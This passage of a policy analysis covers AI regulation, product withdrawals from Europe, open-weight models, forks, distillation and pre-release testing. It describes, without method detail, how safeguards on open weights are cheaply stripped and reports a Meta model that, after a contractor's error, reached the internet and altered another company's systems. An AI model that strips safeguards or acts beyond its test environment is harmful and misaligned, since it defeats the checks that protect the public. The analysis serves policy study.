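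A central enforcer therefore needs outsiders who can challenge its inaction. The GDPR's board challenged Ireland's regulator once there was a draft decision, and raised the fines. The AI Act has a panel of independent scientists who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but they can't overrule the office if it does nothing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a stronger check, because state attorneys general who opt in could receive incident reports and enforce the federal penalties themselves. They could sue a developer even if the federal government had chosen not to, though they would be enforcing federal standards.

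## Withholding a product from a regulated market

A technology company can change which authority it answers to by putting its headquarters in Dublin, but European law still applies to what it sells in Europe. To escape that law, it has to withhold the product from European users. American companies have done this repeatedly since 2023, usually for less than a year. Privacy and competition law led them to do so far more often than AI safety rules did.

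### What a missing product costs

A company can refuse to launch a product in a market, launch it later than elsewhere, or launch it without some features. The earlier condition for leaving a market, C > P, compares the cost of compliance with the profit from the whole market. A company deciding whether to withhold one feature compares that cost only with the profit the feature would add.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company earns $2 billion a year in Europe and that a new voice assistant would add $60 million a year. If making the assistant comply with European law would cost $100 million a year, the company leaves it out and still earns its $2 billion. Europe's large market therefore gives the EU much less leverage over a single feature than over a company's whole business. Launching nine months late would cost the company even less, $45 million once, and regulators might clarify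 the rule in the meantime.

Apple's position is similar. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of its sales last year, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, although Apple's accounts count India, the Middle East and Africa as part of Europe. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe without its newest assistant, so it risks only the sales that depend on the assistant. Launching a product that breaks the EU's Digital Markets Act could bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which is more than a third of Apple's sales in the region.

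Users lose access to withheld products, though some get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. Fortune (2025) found many online guides telling Europeans how to reach Sora, OpenAI's video generator, this way. Businesses can't build a product on such a workaround. In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, six in ten start-ups and small technology companies in the EU and Britain reported delayed access to frontier models, and more than a third of developers said they had to remove or downgrade features. Jones (2025) reports that nearly 60% of the small European companies in the group's survey blamed regulation for delays in product development, as did 44% of small American ones.

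Whether withholding a product protects people depends on the product. Software that ranks job applicants can't treat European applicants unfairly if its developer withholds it from Europe. Withholding a model that helps hackers protects Europeans much less, because attacks can come from abroad.

### Absences from 2023 to 2026

| Product | Absence | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 31 to April 28, 2023 | Four weeks |
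| Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU | March to May 2024 | 71 days |
| Google's AI Overviews in the EU | May 2024 to March 2025, when the first EU countries got them | About ten months |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models in the EU | From September 2024 | No EU license for the 2024 and 2025 versions |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU | October 2024 to April 2025 | About five months |
| Sora in the EU | December 2024 to February 2025 | Under three months |
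| DeepSeek's app in Italy | From January 2025 | No end date in the regulator's order |
| Siri AI on iPhones in the EU | From mid-September 2026 | About six weeks by October 26, and continuing |

In the first case, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. It restored the service, with no change to the law, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

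In May 2023, while the EU was still writing the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He added that OpenAI would try to comply first and that there were technical limits to what was possible (Perrigo, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

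In July 2024, Meta went further and announced that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, and later multimodal models from EU customers. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024). The Decoder noted that the text-only version remained available. Because Meta published the multimodal models as open weights, it enforced the refusal through the license, which gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. They could still use products that others had built with the models.

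DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disputed that European law applied to it. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The authority found the answer inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, provides the best evidence on how common such cases are. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to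 regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data.

These attributions rely on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators. But the comparison with Britain is a partial check, because Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit. GovAI attributes the higher rate in the EU to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If GovAI is right, much of the problem came from how regulators applied the law, and they could fix that without weakening the law itself.

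The count gives minor and leading models equal weight, but Europeans missed little of the leading ones. Claude 3 Opus was the only model to rank as the world's most capable while its web app was unavailable in the EU, and European developers could already build on it through Anthropic's API.

In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain. In June, American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

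### Apple's dispute over Siri AI

The clearest case of withdrawal in 2026 is Apple's, though Apple is not among the four companies in that study. It had already launched Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, months late in Europe (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). On June 8, 2026, it announced that European iPhones and iPads would not get Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, when the new software came out that fall.

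The dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Other companies' assistants must therefore be able to do on an iPhone what Siri AI does. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), this would let any AI system read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection. Apple proposed that rival assistants work through an intermediary program, phased in over 18 months while Siri AI was already available. The European Commission refused. Its spokesman, quoted by Newsday (2026), called the plan a request for an exemption that would deny other assistants an equal chance, and said nothing in the law prevented Apple from launching Siri AI.

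Apple's worry about hijacked assistants is reasonable, but the company is launching Siri AI on European Macs, where outside software already has much freer access. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* treats this as a reason to doubt both sides' security arguments. Apple probably withheld the assistant from iPhones and iPads because the Commission has designated their operating systems, but not the Mac's, as platforms that must open up to rivals.

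Europe's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held "constructive" talks with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in July, according to Techopedia's *European Union Delays Make Siri AI Ground Zero*. The software came out in mid-September, and days later *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (Christoffel, 2026) described the next test version. Siri AI gained French and Spanish on October 26 but was still unavailable to European iPhone users, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026).

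### Refusing to sign the code of practice

Meta took a different approach to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by refusing to sign the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign and follow the code to show that they meet those rules. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Google and most other leading American developers signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

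Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign the code, and it had to prove its compliance to the AI Office in some other way. The refusal was therefore voice rather than exit, and it was not very effective, because the Commission kept the code and most of Meta's main rivals accepted it. Meta's objection also doesn't show that the industry as a whole opposed safety testing, since xAI accepted the safety chapter despite disliking other parts of the code.

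### Did withdrawal change the law?

An exit improves a rule when it reveals that the rule costs more than the harm it prevents, and the government then corrects it. Suppose a testing rule costs companies €500 million a year and prevents €300 million of harm. A company withholds its product and publishes its costs, and the regulator finds a cheaper test that prevents almost as much harm. Now suppose instead that the rule costs €200 million and prevents €300 million of harm, but the government drops it because one very large company threatens to leave. The two cases look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires estimates of both the cost and the harm, and it also helps to check whether small companies with the same problem get the same relief.

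Altman's threat probably changed little. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, answered that the rules were not negotiable, and lawmakers had already agreed on a draft earlier that month. OpenAI had also been lobbying for a year, and documents that Perrigo (2023) obtained from the Commission show that in 2022 it argued against automatically classifying systems like GPT-3 as high-risk. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that classification and gave large models a shorter list of duties. An advocate at European Digital Rights who reviewed OpenAI's paper concluded, "They got what they asked for". The company seems to have achieved this mainly through voice, although officials may have listened more closely because they wanted it to stay.

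Apple has not won changes to the Digital Markets Act either. The Commission said it would not repeal or amend the law in response to Apple's complaints, according to Business Standard (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* called the changes a "partial retreat". But the EU did not postpone enforcement against developers of frontier models.

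Exit threats do not explain the postponement well. The high-risk duties had not begun, so no company had withdrawn a product because of them, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. The FII Institute (2026) disagrees, pointing out that the largest open-source provider held back European releases in 2024 and 2025 because it feared regulatory risk. Companies may well have worried about the Act before it applied. But the delays GovAI studied mostly involved data protection, so a government trying to win back missing products would have changed data protection law first.

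Late technical standards seem to explain the change better. Companies normally show that a high-risk system complies by following detailed standards. Europe's standards bodies had not finished these, so the high-risk duties would have been the hardest part of the Act to meet on time. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* describes the position EU governments adopted in March 2026 as a delay of up to sixteen months, so that these duties would start only once the standards existed.

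European worries about competitiveness also mattered. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for deep reform of EU digital law and later for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. A company with five such systems would pay €146,500 a year, which is negligible for Google but significant for a start-up with twenty employees. The companies with the most reason to complain were therefore often European ones that could not easily leave their home market.

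The United States also applied pressure when President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. This may have made European governments more willing to compromise, but American complaints focused on competition law, digital taxes and rules for online content. The Commission has kept the Digital Markets Act, one of the main targets.

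The postponement therefore only partly meets the test of useful discipline. Companies spend more than necessary when they have no settled way to meet their duties, and waiting for the standards corrects that. But the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for another sixteen months, and an estimate of compliance costs can't show whether the delay was worth it.

Exit more plausibly influenced the rest of the package. In late 2025 the Commission also proposed narrowing the legal definition of personal data and making it easier to train general-purpose models on such data, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). These changes concern the law behind most of the delays. Parliament was still considering the data proposals in July 2026, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

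GovAI found that delays became rarer over time, possibly because regulators had explained how data protection law applies to language models. If so, the clarification gave companies certainty while Europeans kept their rights. GovAI also suggests that delays may have become rarer because the developers had grown into commercial companies with better legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere.

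### Do companies apply strict rules worldwide?

Privacy law provides the clearest example of the Brussels effect in AI. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, whereas the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Mistral, a French company, was the only provider to mention the Act explicitly, and only in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are unlikely to mention duties about dangerous capabilities, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only about three months when the study appeared.

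The companies' safety frameworks are more relevant. These describe which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Meta released its framework in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 took effect later, so neither law can have created the practice, though companies could anticipate both the Act and earlier Californian bills.

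Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework, published in December 2025, supports this reading. On publishing it, the company said much of the content reflected practices it had followed for years. It applies those practices to models it sells worldwide, but mostly because it had already chosen to.

The laws made these promises harder to abandon. Before 2026, a developer could weaken its framework whenever it liked. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and California can fine it for not following its own framework. People outside California also benefit because they can read the same document.

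Legal pressure should matter most for a developer that would otherwise do little. The best evidence of a Brussels effect would therefore be a reluctant company starting a safety test because of the AI Act and then applying the results worldwide. The leading developers' published frameworks can't provide that evidence, because those companies had promised to do much of the work anyway.

Rules about finished services have spread less. Apple can switch Siri AI on or off by region, so the Digital Markets Act has left European iPhones without the assistant and has not opened iPhones elsewhere to rival assistants.

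## How open weights and forks leave a safety regime

Apple can withhold a feature from one region because it still controls the software on the phones it sells. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that kind of control over the model, even if it published them to win users or a reputation, with no thought of regulation.

### What a release contains

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code so that others can study or repeat the training. Most well-known open models come with only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. An outsider can therefore test what such a model does but can't check what its developer trained it on.

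GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model takes more expensive equipment. Three of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold the weights, and a standard server with eight has memory left for many users' requests. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that server costs $24 an hour. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about twenty H200s just to hold its weights. Smaller models can run on home computers, and according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, those that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year earlier or less.

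For a user, leaving a regulated service can save money. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through a long simulated attack on a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

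People can alter an open-weight model by continuing its training on their own examples. A hospital might train it on the layout of its medical records, and a translator might improve its Welsh. People can also use this kind of training to make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June because every request passed through servers it controlled. Z.ai could shut down its service and delete GLM-5.3 from its download page, but the copies on other people's drives would keep working, and their owners could repost them. AISI notes that after an open release, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access or withdraw the model.

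Most safeguards are not included when someone downloads a model's weights. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems are separate from the model, so someone who runs a private copy can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse them easily.

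The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a similar warning in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). CAISI calls such results a lower bound on the risk because it tested the model as Z.ai released it, and users can remove the refusals.

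Anthropic's researchers reached a harsher verdict on the next version, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. But the two government institutes, which have no product to sell, agree on the more important point, that refusals offer little protection once someone holds the weights. Developers are looking for protections that are harder to remove, such as excluding dangerous material from the training data.

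A developer's last chance to act on a bad test result comes before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. If a partner had found a serious danger after the release, Z.ai could only have issued a warning.

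### From the developer to the user

In an invented case, a developer in Beijing publishes a model on an American hosting site. A pseudonymous programmer removes the model's refusals and uploads the fork. A fraudster in a third country rents chips from a cloud company and runs the fork to steal from a pensioner in Lyon. The table shows what each party controls and how the EU AI Act treats them.

| Participant | What they can still control | Position under the AI Act |
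|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Testing, training and the decision to publish | Provider of the model, with fewer duties if the release is open source |
| Hosting site | The files on its own pages | Not the provider of models that others upload |
| Modifier | The changes in the fork | Provider only if the changes are very large |
| Cloud company | The customer's account | No model duties for renting out chips |
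| User | What the model does | Duties for some business uses |

The person who removes the model's refusals is the hardest to hold responsible, because they may be impossible to identify and have probably broken no AI rule. The Beijing developer can say that it shipped the model with refusals. The hosting site must deal with illegal content once someone reports it, but a model without refusals isn't generally illegal. The cloud company rents out machines and normally doesn't look at what its customers do with them.

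The police can still pursue the fraudster, but no company controls access to the forked model. If the fraudster had used a closed model, its developer could have noticed the pattern, closed the account and handed over records. With the fork, the police have to start their investigation with the victim.

### When a fork gets a new provider

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source license does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

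Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license does not qualify for the exemption if it forbids commercial use or requires companies to get permission once they have a certain number of users. The MIT license qualifies, but Meta's Llama licenses do not, because they require the largest companies to ask permission.

Models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger posed by the most capable models, get no exemption. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents even if the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, 3% below the threshold, but no outside estimate is precise enough to show whether the model is above or below it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, appears to be clearly below. The Commission can also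 designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so a developer can't rely on staying below the threshold to avoid these duties. But the AI Office would have to decide quickly, because an order to withdraw an open model removes only the official copy.

The guidelines also deal with forks. A modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For ordinary models, the modifier's duties then cover only the modification. These are the limits for four open-weight models, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the original training:

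| Model | Original training (operations) | One third |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, July 2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

A common approximation for the computing that training requires is

operations = 6 × N × T

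where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and T is the number of tokens in the training text. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its parameters at a time. Suppose a law firm adapts it with one billion tokens of contracts and judgments, roughly the length of 7,500 books. That takes 6 × 22 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The limit is some 12,000 times higher. To reach it, the firm would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens.

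The difference in cost is just as large. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, the law firm's project would take about 93 chip-hours, or less than $300 at $3 an hour. Reaching the limit would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $3.4 million, far more than most people who post forks online spend.

This threshold keeps thousands of hospitals, students and small companies from becoming model providers each time they adapt a model, which would leave the AI Office with more providers than it could supervise. But the amount of computing is a poor proxy for danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, while teaching it Welsh grammar from a huge library takes a lot. The limit also rises with the computing used to train the original model. A modifier of Llama 3.1 405B could use more than 10²⁵ operations, enough for a new model to be presumed a systemic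 risk, before becoming a provider under the one-third test. If four people in turn each add 30% of the original computing, none of them becomes a provider unless the AI Office counts their work together.

A fork that becomes part of a product is easier to regulate. From December 2027, a company that uses one to rank job applicants will have the same duties under the EU AI Act as it would for any other high-risk system, however little it changed the model. The Act therefore covers forks that businesses sell more fully than those that people post for free.

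American state law leaves out even more, since New York's computing threshold is about ten times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag the best closed models by only months, so these gaps in the law matter for frontier risks. If the lag were years, the dangerous models would all be closed. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better. It then averages the time between the two dates. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

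In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months. The second estimate is lenient towards open models because, to allow for the margin of error in the scores, Epoch treats an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, which suggests a similar lag, since the frontier gains 14 points a year and takes almost seven months to gain 8.

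Public benchmarks probably overstate open models' abilities, because their developers may train more directly for tests that everyone can see. In CAISI's evaluation, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of fixing software problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests measure different skills, so the contrast doesn't prove that Z.ai trained for the public one. But estimates based only on private benchmarks put open models' lag at eight to ten months, compared with four to six on public ones.

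Unreleased models also make the published figures too low. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in July. The index records a lag of four months, although the company was six months ahead. The difference matters more for a race between companies or countries than for protection against misuse, because hospitals and software makers can't use an unreleased model to prepare.

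Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills range from four to seven months. In July 2026, AISI put the lag for recent open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The same month, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model released six months earlier in overall ability, and one released only four months earlier in hacking skills. The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that it was six to seven months behind closed models.

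AISI's July figures and Epoch's October figures come from different tests, so they don't show that open models' lag in hacking grew. However, AISI had warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would keep up with two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those models had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen.

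*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall figures, using a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on the date, the country and the skill measured.

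### What restricting closed models buys

Governments have so far focused on closed models. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Suppose a government restricts a closed model for D months, and an open model with the same ability appears after L months. The restriction keeps the ability away from attackers for

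the smaller of D and L

If a government restricts a model for twelve months and open-weight models match it after six and a half, the restriction works for only those six and a half months. For the remaining five and a half, it mostly burdens law-abiding customers, since attackers can download an open model that is just as capable.

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general sale. The company instead gave it to trusted defenders under a program called Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released the weights around August 28. The defenders therefore had about 143 days, including the two weeks that Z.ai waited before releasing the weights. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help,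 but it may still be weaker. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from the release of GLM-5.3, that model matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and the defenders' head start on Mythos Preview's full ability lasted longer than 143 days.

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users are protected from a flaw only once the software maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Suppose a defender finds a flaw in a hospital's record system on day 60, and the supplier ships a fix on day 90. A hospital that takes 45 days to install it is safe on day 135, eight days before the open model arrives on day 143. A hospital that takes 90 days is exposed from day 143 to day 180.

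Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Software makers can therefore gain as much from delivering fixes faster as from a longer restriction. If the second hospital cut its installation time from 90 days to 50, it would be safe before day 143 without any change in the rules.

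Defenders can keep their head start if companies give them each new model first and wait at least as long as the lag before releasing it more widely. Their tools will then always be several months newer than those attackers can download. This advantage shrinks if the lag does. The midpoints of AISI's ranges for 2025 and 2026 imply that the lag fell from roughly eight months to between five and six.

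A few months help less against other dangers. Companies can update a browser in days, but no government can be confident of developing and distributing a vaccine against an engineered disease within 143 days. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested. Delaying the closed model gives society less chance to prepare for risks like these, and the decision to publish weights matters more.

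If the export order against Fable 5 had lasted until November 4, foreigners could have replaced the model with a Chinese one of greater overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the index Raschka uses, became available for download that day, 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Customers who switch during a ban may not come back, and the government loses whatever influence it had over how they use AI.

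### Distillation

A rival can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weights never leave the original developer, so export controls on weights and rules against theft don't stop it. The resulting model isn't a fork, because it contains none of the original's parameters, and the rival can publish it under any license.

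The amount of text copied from a model is a poor measure of how much ability the copying transfers. Suppose a rival collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, these two billion tokens would cost $50,000. By the formula above, Qwen3-235B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many. But a developer can use the copied answers late in training, when the model learns to reason through problems and use tools, and when a few excellent examples may make a large difference.

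The White House has accused Chinese developers of large, covert distillation campaigns. Its memorandum of April 23, 2026, argued that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains Z.ai's progress more simply, saying that the company is very good at its work and has been building language models for longer than almost anyone else.

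GLM-5.2 did much worse on CAISI's private software test than on the public one, which gives the White House some support. But a model whose developer trained it hard for public benchmarks, without copying anyone, would show the same pattern.

According to Axios, Z.ai trained its open model GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai could not easily have collected Mythos Preview's answers in bulk, because Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners. Yet GLM-5.3 appeared within five months with similar skills. Z.ai may still have distilled other closed models that were on general sale. But the case suggests that keeping one dangerous model away from the public won't delay open equivalents much while its developer and competitors sell others that are nearly as good.

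## What rules can still reach after release, and whether forks keep regulators and vendors honest

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over the copies, but governments keep some control. Rules can apply before publication, while the developer is training and testing the model. Afterward, they can apply to the websites that distribute the model, the cloud companies that run it and the organizations that buy products built on it.

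### Testing before the weights are public

A test before release can keep a dangerous model from becoming public, which no later measure can do. But testers have to consider how other people could modify the model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 and, as a test, trained it to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models people could already use. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

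OpenAI's standard is less cautious than it sounds because it depends on what other developers do. If one of them publishes a more dangerous model without testing it, every later developer can truthfully say that its model adds no new danger.

Tests that count refusals are of little use for open models. It took an estimated $4,400 to lower the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to a congressional report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Ability tests are harder to defeat this way. British and American government institutes ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the American standards agency. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes could publish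 this result, but neither has the power to block a release.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the White House's voluntary review appears to exempt open models, even though publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently not need the same review.

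### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Retraining can quickly restore an ability that a developer has only suppressed, but it should take much longer if the model never learned the underlying facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they left out material on dangerous biology.

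The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen". This was about 8% of the documents in the main training text. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

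The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

The computing for such an attack is cheap. By the approximation used for the law firm's model, 300 million tokens take

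6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 could do that in about nine hours for less than $30. The attacker's main difficulty is identifying and collecting enough suitable text, equal to about 2,250 books.

More filtering also can't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool. No defense in the study withstood retraining combined with such a search. The study tested knowledge with exam-style questions, so it does not directly show how much the models could help someone make a weapon. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a model that large might work out some of what the filter removed.

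Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in October the company removed cyberattack material from the training of K3's successor, so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then measured how many real software flaws each model could exploit:

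| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

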